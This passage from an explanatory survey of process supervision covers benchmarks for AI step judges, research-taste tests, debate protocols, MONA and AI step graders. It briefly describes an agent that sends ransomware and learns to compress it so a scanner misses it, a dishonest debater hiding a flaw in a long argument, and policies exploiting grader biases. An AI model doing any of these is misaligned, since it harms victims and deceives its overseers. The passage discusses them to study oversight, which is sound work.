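| Qwen3 30B, with extended reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Based on the share of each label in the dataset, about 63% of all steps deserved +1, so a judge that approved every step would have scored about 63% in the first column. The best model scored roughly halfway between that baseline and 100%, and most of the smaller models scored below the baseline. All of these models were several generations old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

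Even imperfect step labels helped judges choose among finished runs. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, Fan and colleagues had judges pick one of eight attempts. A majority vote among the attempts was right 49.1% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning was right 56.6% of the time when it picked the first attempt it judged successful, and 64.2% when it also used its own step labels to choose among the promising attempts. Step labels helped all five judges in this comparison, by 2 to 15 points, but three still did no more than two points better than the majority vote.

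A weak agent can still have a high share of correct steps. The smallest of the five agents had the lowest success rate, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making many more mistakes.

### Why neutral steps are hard to recognise

The judges leaned towards approval, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as correct. Only about 5% of the steps were neutral, so a judge could mislabel all of them and still score about 95% overall.

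Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what makes a step neutral. For example, whether a search was useful often depends on whether the agent later relies on the results. The judges in this test could read the later steps and still got many of these cases wrong, and a rater who has to decide at the time of the search has less information.

Neutral and wrong steps can also look identical. Suppose an agent searches for a company's annual report and finds nothing. The first search gets a label of 0 because it was reasonable, though it failed. If the agent sends the same query again, that step gets −1 because it repeats a failed action. If the agent had misread the question and was looking for the wrong company, even the first search gets −1 because it follows from an earlier mistake. To tell these cases apart, a judge has to track the earlier steps, including errors the agent never noticed.

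If a developer trains an agent on the labels, marking neutral steps as wrong discourages it from exploring, and marking them as correct rewards it for activity that achieves nothing.

### Comparing whole runs

Judges can avoid labelling single steps by comparing two complete runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind, Plan-RewardBench. The judge sees both runs, including what the tools returned, and picks the better one. About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by various models. The rest were deliberately damaged, some very slightly. In some pairs, the tool calls and their outputs are unchanged and only the agent's own text is worse, for example because it still relies on a condition the user has since changed.

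A panel of three AI judges produced most of the answer key, so the test partly measures agreement with other models. People checked a sample of 291 pairs. Two of them chose independently, and their agreement depended on the kind of task:

| What the runs tested | Pairs checked | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 51 | 0.86 |
| Recognising that the tools are irrelevant or missing | 80 | 0.81 |
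| Recovering from errors | 80 | 0.75 |
| Complex planning | 80 | 0.71 |

The samples are small and the differences modest, but the order fits the idea that it is easier to judge whether a step is allowed than whether it advances the task. Judging whether an agent gave harmful help is close to applying a rule, while comparing two plans that both more or less work requires weighing redundant calls against missed steps.

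The runs had between 2 and 64 turns, and Wang and colleagues found that AI judges of every type were much less accurate on the long ones. The judges assessed finished runs, so the difficulty of forecasting can't explain the decline, and keeping track of a long run is hard even after it is over.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

Judges can tell that a run went wrong more easily than they can find where. In AgentProcessBench, every judge with a reasonable step score was worse at locating the first error than at labeling steps, and the gap was 16 points for the best judge. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because one early mistake makes many later steps wrong. A judge that notices the problem late can still label most of the bad steps correctly while missing the one that caused them. The step score therefore makes judges look better than they are, because they get credit for each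 later error they label correctly, even when all of those errors follow from the same mistake.

The gap between the step score and the score for locating the first error is wider on harder tasks. Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning had a step score 2.9 points lower on the web research in GAIA than on simple Wikipedia questions, and its score for locating the first error was 16.8 points lower.

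The judges' mistakes also seem to cluster. On the customer-service tasks, where runs averaged about 14 steps, the best judge labelled 83.4% of steps correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would get eight steps in a row right only

0.834⁸ ≈ 23%

of the time, and so would seldom locate an error at the eighth step. In fact it located the first error in 63.6% of these runs. Part of the difference comes from runs without any errors, and from mix-ups between neutral and correct steps, which don't affect this measure. The rest suggests that the judge understood some runs well and others badly.

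Reading a run can also suggest a convincing but false cause for a failure. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, studied agents on computer-security tasks. In one task, the agent had to find a piece of information, carry out other actions, and then use what it had found. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, which looked like poor memory. Intermediate checkpoints showed that in many of the failed runs the model had never seen the information, so forgetting could not have caused those failures.

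Shao and colleagues then tested this explanation. In 92 versions of the task, they gave the agent either a hint about how to tell the computer services apart or a message of the same length with no useful content. The agent found the information in 95.4% of runs with the hint, compared with 65.5% without it. This experiment is much stronger evidence about the cause of a failure than a judge's opinion. But when they repeated it with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint made the agent less likely to find the information, and finding it no longer reliably predicted success, so a rater who had learned from the older model where such runs fail would have focused on the wrong step.

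### What safety researchers prefer

A judge can check what an agent's tools return, but has much less to check when judging the choice of a research project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, using questions derived from real ones. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, so neither the researchers nor the models had results to look at.

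The researchers agreed with each other surprisingly little. For two proposals on the same question, the table compares each researcher's preference with the preferences of colleagues from a different discussion pair.

| Preferences included | Agreement with colleagues |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence and at least two points apart, after discussion | 83% |

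Tossing a coin would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement became clear only when the researcher felt sure. The last row comes from fewer than 20 pairs. To get a larger test, Baig and colleagues added pairs of proposals on different questions and kept only those with strong confidence and a gap of two points. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the answer key on 77% of the resulting 92 pairs. This figure therefore applies to comparisons that one of the experts found easy. On ordinary pairs of plausible proposals, experts were close to chance.

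The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of the pairs, and the others scored as low as 41%. On 92 independent pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Some proposals appear in ten of the pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the real margin of error is wider. Fable 5 was at best slightly better than chance, and none of the other models was clearly better than chance.

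Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Despite instructions not to, the models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, a consistent error that a policy can learn to exploit. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

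A commenter on the post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers' schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The results partly support the objection. Fable 5 scored 48% when set to think briefly and 60% at maximum effort, though it was the only model that improved consistently with more thinking.

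More time would not remove every disagreement. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the researchers' discussions to sort their disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Careful reading fixes the misreadings, and running the experiments could settle many of the disputes about facts. Researchers with different priorities would still disagree after seeing the results.

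### Experiments that have to pay off

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores research decisions by their results on eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model under test proposes an experiment in words. A separate AI programmer, the same one in every run, carries it out and reports back, so the model's own programming skill doesn't affect the score. The model then decides what to try next, and it can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip.

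Twenty-four experts, at least two per task, worked with the same AI programmer under the same limits. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. The best expert attempt at each task became the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Among the leading models, efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result had doubled only about every 15 months. The models were improving more by reaching a given result faster than by finding results that experts couldn't reach.

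In TasteVal, the model had to choose each experiment before seeing its result, as a rater of research steps would. But it then saw how well the experiment had done on validation data and could change its approach. TasteVal therefore scores a whole series of choices made with feedback, and doesn't measure how often individual choices were right.

### How both results can be true

A model can be near chance at predicting experts' preferences and still be better than experts at choosing experiments, in part because experts may prefer the wrong ones. If ten experiments are possible and the two that would work are not among the experts' favourites, a model that picks those two will score low on agreement despite choosing well. Jaffe and Sherburn note that TASTE scores models against expert preferences, not realised outcomes. But nothing in TASTE suggests that the models detected something the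 experts had missed, and the models' sensitivity to the order of the proposals suggests that they did not.

Feedback probably explains more. Suppose one researcher's experiments improve the result one time in ten, and another's one time in five. The second researcher needs half as many experiments per improvement, even though four out of five still fail. Someone rating those experiments in advance would have to predict which ones will work. In TasteVal, a modest edge adds up over many experiments, whereas in TASTE the judge gets one guess per pair and no chance to correct it.

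The tasks also differ. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the model problems they had chosen for quick feedback and easily verified results, whereas TASTE concerns whether a problem is worth working on. Some of TASTE's proposals are about dangers from AI systems that don't exist yet, and no test score could show whether those proposals are worth pursuing.

In 2025 Joe Carlsmith distinguished between evaluating research by its output and by the process that produced it. TasteVal relies on output, because every task ends in a number. Much safety research produces no such number, so developers training an AI to do it have to rely more on judging the process. But TASTE found little agreement about research decisions of this kind, even among professional researchers.

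### Interpreting, designing and choosing

Other tests of research judgment suggest that the difficulty depends on the type of decision. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decisions from the records of biology laboratories. An agent gets everything the laboratory knew at the time, except its interpretation and decision, and has to commit to the next step. The team marks each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

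The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues tested them with one-sentence hints and concluded that the agents had the knowledge they needed but had trouble seeing which part of it mattered. As in TASTE, the agents were judged against what experts did, which may not have been the best choice. The sample of 20 decisions is also small.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading researcher in political science. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar division on a much larger scale in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the research literature of four fields up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in those fields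 published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but were far behind in the specific approaches they proposed.

Publications and citations are questionable standards, because a field can overlook a good idea. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project from 2025, had models predict from summaries which of two papers would collect citations faster. The models were bad at it, and the project's developers suspected that citation speed was a poor measure of a paper's worth.

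All these tests leave out decisions for which nobody can name a right answer. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) explicitly excludes them by defining a research decision as one with a "defensible ground truth" to score it against. It lists 24 types, from assessing evidence to knowing when to ask someone else, and its benchmark covers ten of them. A rater in a real project also has to judge the decisions these tests leave out, which may well be harder.

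### Which steps judges get right

People agree most on whether an agent broke a rule or gave harmful help, and nearly as much on whether it misread a tool's output or claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't. In early 2026, the best AI judges matched about four in five human labels on agents' steps. They found the first error in about two out of three runs, and were unreliable at judging steps that were reasonable but useless. In research, models are good at interpreting results and increasingly good at designing a study once someone has chosen the question. They are near chance at predicting which questions or projects experts would prefer to pursue, and the experts barely agree with each other unless the options differ greatly.

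However, the judges of agents' steps saw complete runs, while the judges of research decisions saw no consequences. Part of the gap between their scores may come from hindsight rather than the kind of step. The high scores for agents are also the least relevant to process supervision, because a rater scoring a step before the outcome is known would not see the rest of the run.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) has a design that could separate the two. It uses points in engineering and research tasks where an agent could have taken either of two next steps. The judge sees the task, the run so far and a neutral description of both options, and picks the better one. The correct answer is the option whose branch ended better. One screening test removes pairs that a model can settle from the wording of the options alone. A second removes pairs where neither option clearly did better, as judged by a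 model that sees both complete branches and their scores.

If each option is continued only once, the answer key also reflects luck, because an unrelated blunder can follow a good step. Running several continuations from each option would reduce this problem. Researchers could then show the same judges each pair twice, once cut off at the decision and once with the rest of the run but without the scores. The difference in accuracy would show how much of a judge's skill depends on hindsight.

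## Judging steps the rater could not have found

A developer who wants an AI to outdo people will eventually have to rate steps that no person would have proposed. The standard example comes from the board game Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. Commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

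In an online discussion, *What was so great about Move 37*, the main developer of the Go program KataGo writes that modern programs, which are stronger than AlphaGo, barely change their evaluation of the game after the move. Lee's reply was fine, and AlphaGo had other moves that were about as good. Move 37 was good, but some of its fame may be due to outcome bias.

Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was also a 1-in-10,000 choice, and AlphaGo answered it with a mistake. The program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that estimate did not collapse until move 87, according to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016). Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new move. A rater watching live could not have told the good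 moves from the bad by how strange they looked or how confident the program was.

A rater may be able to check a step they would never have thought of, or follow it with help. In other cases, they may be able to judge it only by its results.

### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proofs are the best example of steps that people can check but not invent. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can verify every inference. AlphaProof was an early AI system that proved formal statements. Hassabis describes it as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof and another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, were together the first to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring at the silver level.

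A person can trust such a proof without being as good at mathematics as the AI. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this takes no longer for a long proof than for a short one.

However, the checker tests only whether a step is valid. Suppose a model could begin a proof with any of 1,000 true lemmas, but only three of them help prove the theorem. The checker accepts all 1,000, so training on its approvals would not teach the model which lemma to try. In Rad and colleagues' terms, the checker's *J* is 1 if "good" means valid, but 0 for these lemmas if "good" means useful, because it accepts useful and useless lemmas at the same rate.

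A developer can get around this by rewarding finished proofs, which is outcome supervision. According to Hassabis, AlphaProof learned by combining language models with reinforcement learning and search. A system like this can discover useful lemmas by trial and error, without anyone predicting which ones will help. The main safety objection to outcome supervision is weak here, because the AI can earn the reward only by proving the theorem, as long as it can't tamper with the checker or the statement.

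### Narrowing a dispute until a person can settle it

Most steps in engineering or research have no formal statement to check. A rater may still be able to judge them using AI debate, in which one AI defends a claim, another attacks it, and a person decides who is right. The debaters repeatedly break the claim into smaller ones and focus on one they disagree about.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a piece of software. A second AI, the critic, objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it line by line. The critic then disputes a single line, which relies on a library of existing code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. A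 person can check the version number in a minute, without understanding the rest of the change.

Debate suits process supervision because the rater gets help before anyone acts on the step. An early theoretical result showed that a judge with little computing power could reach correct answers to extremely hard problems by watching two debaters with unlimited computing power. But real debaters have limits, and the method fails if the honest one can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument.

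### A flaw that nobody can locate

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which every step looked plausible. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

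Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. The debater divides the whole numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. To identify it, the honest debater would have to work out roughly where the factor lies, which is as hard as factoring the number. A judge who picks a range at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one with the false claim.

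Step ratings can fail in the same way even when they are as accurate as anyone could make them. If the factor is equally likely to be in any range, the best rating for each claim is a 99.9% chance of being true. Every step gets an excellent score, and the argument is certainly false. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues' grader did to rank solutions, would give the argument a

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

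chance of being sound. The multiplication goes wrong because it treats the claims as independent, when in fact one of them has to be false.

A judge could learn to distrust this particular argument about ranges, but the dishonest physics arguments were harder to dismiss because they looked much like honest ones. An honest argument can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive several. They believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out a research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for debate to work.

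### Estimating instead of searching

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Their version has a *prover*, which makes the argument, and an *estimator*, which says how likely each part of it is to be true:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
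3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks this subclaim into smaller ones, the estimator rates those, and the process repeats until a person can judge the last claim directly.

In each round, the prover earns on average

stake × direction × (new probability − old probability)

and the estimator loses the same amount. The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The new probability is the one that the estimator's ratings of the smaller claims imply. In the last round, the human verdict replaces it. The stakes grow from round to round, so the human verdict has the most weight.

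Suppose the dishonest prover divides the factoring problem into only ten ranges. The estimator says that each claim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one of them is false. It can therefore give the whole argument a probability of zero without knowing where the flaw is. The prover, which doesn't know either, picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. If a person could settle the matter at once, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the rest of the time:

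0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Obfuscation no longer pays, because the prover can win only by knowing something about a subclaim that the estimator has missed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any prover, some estimator can ensure that the prover gains almost nothing by being dishonest. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only if the prover breaks claims into a few subclaims at a time.

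### True arguments that lose

An honest prover isn't sure to win under these rules. It must be able to answer every subquestion its argument raises, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A low ρ means the argument tolerates errors well.

Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies do. That conclusion fails only if at least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are wrong. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are overturned, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. For a chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right, ρ equals the number of steps, so a thousand-step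 chain can fail every time even though each step fails only once in a thousand times.

If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the estimator can defeat the claim by casting a little doubt on every part of the argument. The protocol can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer to reject both. A rater using the method would reject some sound steps, but an obfuscated argument would seldom lead the rater to approve a bad one.

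Even stable arguments may produce a weak training signal. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1/256 on a scale where the last round is worth at most 1. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that to distinguish honest from dishonest provers, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the precision.

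An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. The corrected definition limits each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong, while the old one used its chance of being wrong given the other subclaims.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. The original problem was to distinguish true arguments from obfuscated false ones, and rejecting anything that might be obfuscated was always a safe option. Barnes saw some hope that stable arguments are common in practice. The honest debaters in 2020 might have done better if they had relied more on several independent lines of evidence.

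Experiments have not yet shown how common such arguments are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests in which debates between language models helped other models judge more accurately, but Irving thought experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. The first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate used multiple-choice questions that require several steps of reasoning about long texts. It ran into a failure that the researchers traced to a mismatch between what the theorems assume and how this kind of training works, rather than to small models alone.

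Jacob Pfau suggested a test that comes closer to rating research. The debaters would see a textbook proof, but the judge would not. They would argue about whether the proof uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking validity would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to explain why one approach is more natural than another, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

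### Reasons that nobody can put into words

Debate can help a rater only if somebody can state the reasons for a step. KataGo's developer doubts that this is possible for Move 37. The move leads to fairly simple sequences of play, but it is hard to sense whether the resulting positions will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves. KataGo's neural network gives the move a weight of about 25% before KataGo searches ahead, so the choice resembles intuition more than calculation. The developer expects that any explanation in words would satisfy people's curiosity without helping them find such moves.

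In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes uses Move 37 to argue that rating steps in advance has an unavoidable cost:

1. A rater who scores a step in advance can reward only the merits that the rater, or someone helping, can see.
2. Some steps are good for reasons that people can't see.
3. Training on such ratings therefore gives an AI no reason to take those steps.

Careful audits with AI assistance would reduce this cost, but Byrnes doesn't expect them to eliminate it.

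How much it matters depends on how common such steps are. The person who started the discussion of Move 37 suspects that they are rare, because people can understand most strategies AI systems have discovered once someone explains them. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 gave supporting characters extra resources early on, which human players usually didn't do. That strategy is easy to grasp, but the strategies people have managed to describe are a biased sample. KataGo's developer says that Go programs often suggest moves only slightly better than the ones professionals would consider, and that no human can match the programs at building up small advantages. If that is typical, the main harm from requiring reasons would be the loss of hundreds of small improvements that nobody can explain, rather than the loss of one brilliant move.

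### When the loss is worth accepting

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback of MONA because the method also excludes harmful steps that people understand equally badly. In Go, winning is exactly what the developers want, so a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. When the measure of success is flawed, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands may be a real discovery, or it may have led to an unfamiliar situation in which the measure is wrong. People can't count on being able to tell which.

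The MONA paper describes a hypothetical agent that learns to make money by operating a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the malicious code. If developers use the scanner's results as a reward in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, an overseer who has never thought of compression has no reason to prefer compressed code, so training doesn't reinforce the trick. An agent trained this way would not learn AlphaGo's Move 37 for the same reason.

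A rough calculation shows when the price is worth paying. Let *h* be the share of harmful strategies among the incomprehensible ones that ordinary training would find. Let *L* be the average loss from a harmful one and *G* the average gain from a good one. Excluding them all is better if

*h* × *L* > (1 − *h*) × *G*

If a harmful strategy loses 1,000 times as much as a good one gains, it is better to exclude all strategies the rater could not have found once more than about one in 1,000 of them is harmful. In Go, this harmful share, *h*, is close to zero, and the worst result is a lost game. The same is true of formal proofs, where a failed attempt uses up only computing time. An agent that controls a company's bank account or security systems could do damage that nobody can undo, so even a very small *h* may be too high.

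Developers can't measure *h* directly, because people can't judge the strategies in question. They have to base their choice on how well their measure of success captures what they want and how much harm the agent could do before anyone noticed. More capable agents make this choice harder, because they may find more valuable strategies and more ways to exploit a flawed measure.

The loss may shrink if raters can learn from results in a setting where mistakes do little harm. Fan Hui, a professional who had spent months playing against AlphaGo, also found Move 37 strange at first, but within about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the stones already on the board. KataGo's developer thinks today's professionals may have better intuitions about such moves, mainly from practising with strong programs rather than from having the moves explained. Raters of long research projects would get such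 practice far more slowly.

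## Whether AI graders inherit the outcomes they were built to replace

Human step ratings are slow and expensive, even when AI debate helps the rater, so developers often use AI step graders instead. A grader has to get its standards from somewhere. If it gets them from results, training on its ratings may amount to training on results after all. This inheritance argument has three premises:

1. A step grader takes its standards from the data and models its developers build it from.
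2. All the practical sources contain information about outcomes.
3. Training against a grader rewards whatever its sources rewarded.

If all three hold, AI step graders bring back the incentives that process supervision is supposed to remove.

### Labels from completed solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. This let them label steps automatically:

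1. Take a mathematics problem with a known answer and a solution that a model has written in steps.
2. Cut the solution off after the first step, and have another model, the *completer*, finish it eight times.
3. Compare the eight final answers with the known answer.
4. Label the step. The hard rule gives it 1 if any completion is right and 0 if none is. The soft rule gives it the share of completions that are right.
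5. Do the same for each later step, then train a grader to predict the labels from the problem and the steps so far.

They labelled about 440,000 solutions, using the hard rule to train their grader.

Suppose the completer is the weak model from the earlier example, and the problem is to solve *x*³ = 4*x*. After the invalid division by *x*, six of its eight completions give the full answer of −2, 0 and 2, and the other two leave out 0.

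| Step | Validity | Right completions | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Valid | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Divides by *x* | Invalid | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Proves the lemma about turning points | Valid | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 |

The hard rule gives all three steps the same label, and the soft rule scores the invalid step, the division, highest. If the completer never checked for lost solutions, the division would get 0 under both rules. A rollout label therefore measures how likely one particular model is to succeed from a step, not whether the step is valid.

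Adding completions makes the soft label more precise but the hard label more lenient. If a completer recovers from an invalid step 10% of the time, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and over 99% with 64. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 grade-school steps by hand and found that the hard label was right 86% of the time with four completions. Its accuracy fell when they added more, which they attributed to wrongly approved steps.

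Labels were also much worse when the completer's training data left out the questions it was labelling, so the paper concludes that a completer should learn the questions in advance. That isn't possible for a research problem without a known answer.

### How often rollout labels are wrong

Alibaba's Qwen team trained a grader on rollout labels and was disappointed with the result. Their paper, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), compares three sources of labels. The team tested each grader on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which experts have marked the first error. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the first error and the percentage of sound solutions it accepts. The team also had each grader pick the best of eight solutions to other problems,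 and judged each pick only by its final answer.

| Source of the step labels | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest olympiad set | F1, average of four sets | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (860,000 solutions) | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge (the same solutions) | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (264,000 samples) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

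The rollout labels worked well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. On the hardest set, the grader trained on them accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, compared with 95% for the grader trained on the judge's labels. This is probably because the completer often failed on hard problems even from a valid step, so the step got a 0. *SCAN* (2025) also attributes errors in rollout labels mainly to the limits of the completer.

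The order of the three graders reverses in the last column, though the differences are small and a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, did better than any of them. Scoring graders by the final answers of the solutions they pick doesn't penalise them for overlooking a bad step in a solution that happens to reach the right answer, and it can penalise a stricter grader for rejecting that solution.

To reduce the errors, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the AI judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This removed about 60% of the data, but a grader trained on the remaining 40% found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instead uses an AI judge to check whether the completer corrects the step under review, and lowers the step's label if it does. That would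 catch the repaired division in the example. This check and a training method that gradually revises doubtful labels together raised average F1 by up to 27 points.

Solutions with a right answer and a wrong step are the most direct test of the third premise, because a grader that had simply inherited outcomes would accept them. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on two sets of labels. It located the error in 3.8% of these solutions when trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels, averaged over four problem sets, and in 38.2% when trained on OpenAI's human labels. Their final grader, trained on labels that had passed the agreement filter, reached 53.9%, even though rollouts had helped to produce those labels. A grader can therefore learn from outcomes and still find a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

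Human labels aren't free of outcomes either. OpenAI's raters knew the correct final answer when they judged the steps.

### Step rewards from final answers alone

Rollout labels take a lot of computation. If a solution has ten steps and each needs eight completions, the completer must write 80 endings to label that one solution. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated that this approach took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ordinary outcome grader. They showed how to get step scores from the outcome grader itself.

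Their method uses two copies of a language model. One, the reference, stays fixed. Training changes the other, the grader, so that it gives solutions with right answers a higher probability than the reference does, and solutions with wrong answers a lower one. The score of a step *y*ₜ is then

*r*(*y*ₜ) = β × log(*p*(*y*ₜ) / *p*₀(*y*ₜ))

where *p* is the grader's probability of writing that step after everything before it, *p*₀ is the reference's, and β sets the scale. With β = 0.05, a line that the grader finds twice as likely as the reference does scores about +0.035, and one it finds half as likely scores −0.035. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so these step scores add up to the score of the whole. Training on whole solutions thus produces step scores without any step labels, which is why researchers call them *implicit process rewards*.

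Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total of these scores is a kind of average over the ways the reference model might finish the solution:

*Q* = β × log E[*e*^(*R*/β)]

*R* is the grader's score for a finished solution, and E averages over the reference model's completions. *Q* always lies between the average of *R*, which corresponds to the soft rule, and its maximum, which corresponds to the hard rule. If half the completions score 1 and half score 0, *Q* is 0.51 when β is 10, 0.62 when β is 1, and 0.93 when β is 0.1. The step score is the change in *Q*, so it estimates progress, with success defined by the final answer. Adding *Math-Shepherd* step labels to the training data didn't improve the grader.

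A grader that never changes can become unreliable as the policy starts to write solutions unlike those the grader learned from. To address this, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that updates the grader throughout training. In each round, the policy writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. The grader learns from the solutions and the results of those checks, then scores each solution's steps. The policy learns from the step scores and the results combined. On difficult mathematics problems, PRIME scored 6.9% higher than training on outcomes alone and needed 2.5 times less data.

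PRIME trains its step grader on outcomes, so it needs no human step labels. The result of each solution changes how the grader will rate similar steps in the next round, and it also enters the policy's reward directly.

### Judges that never see the answer

An AI judge can also assess a step by reading it, much as a human rater would. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) labelled steps this way, without reference answers. The team had a model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model then verified every solution 16 times, with instructions to check the reasoning, calculations and logic of each step and mark it correct or incorrect, with no partial credit. The majority verdict became the step's label. For each solution, the team kept one written verification that matched the majority on every step, and trained the grader on these.

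| How the team produced the labels | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| One verification per solution | 63.9 |
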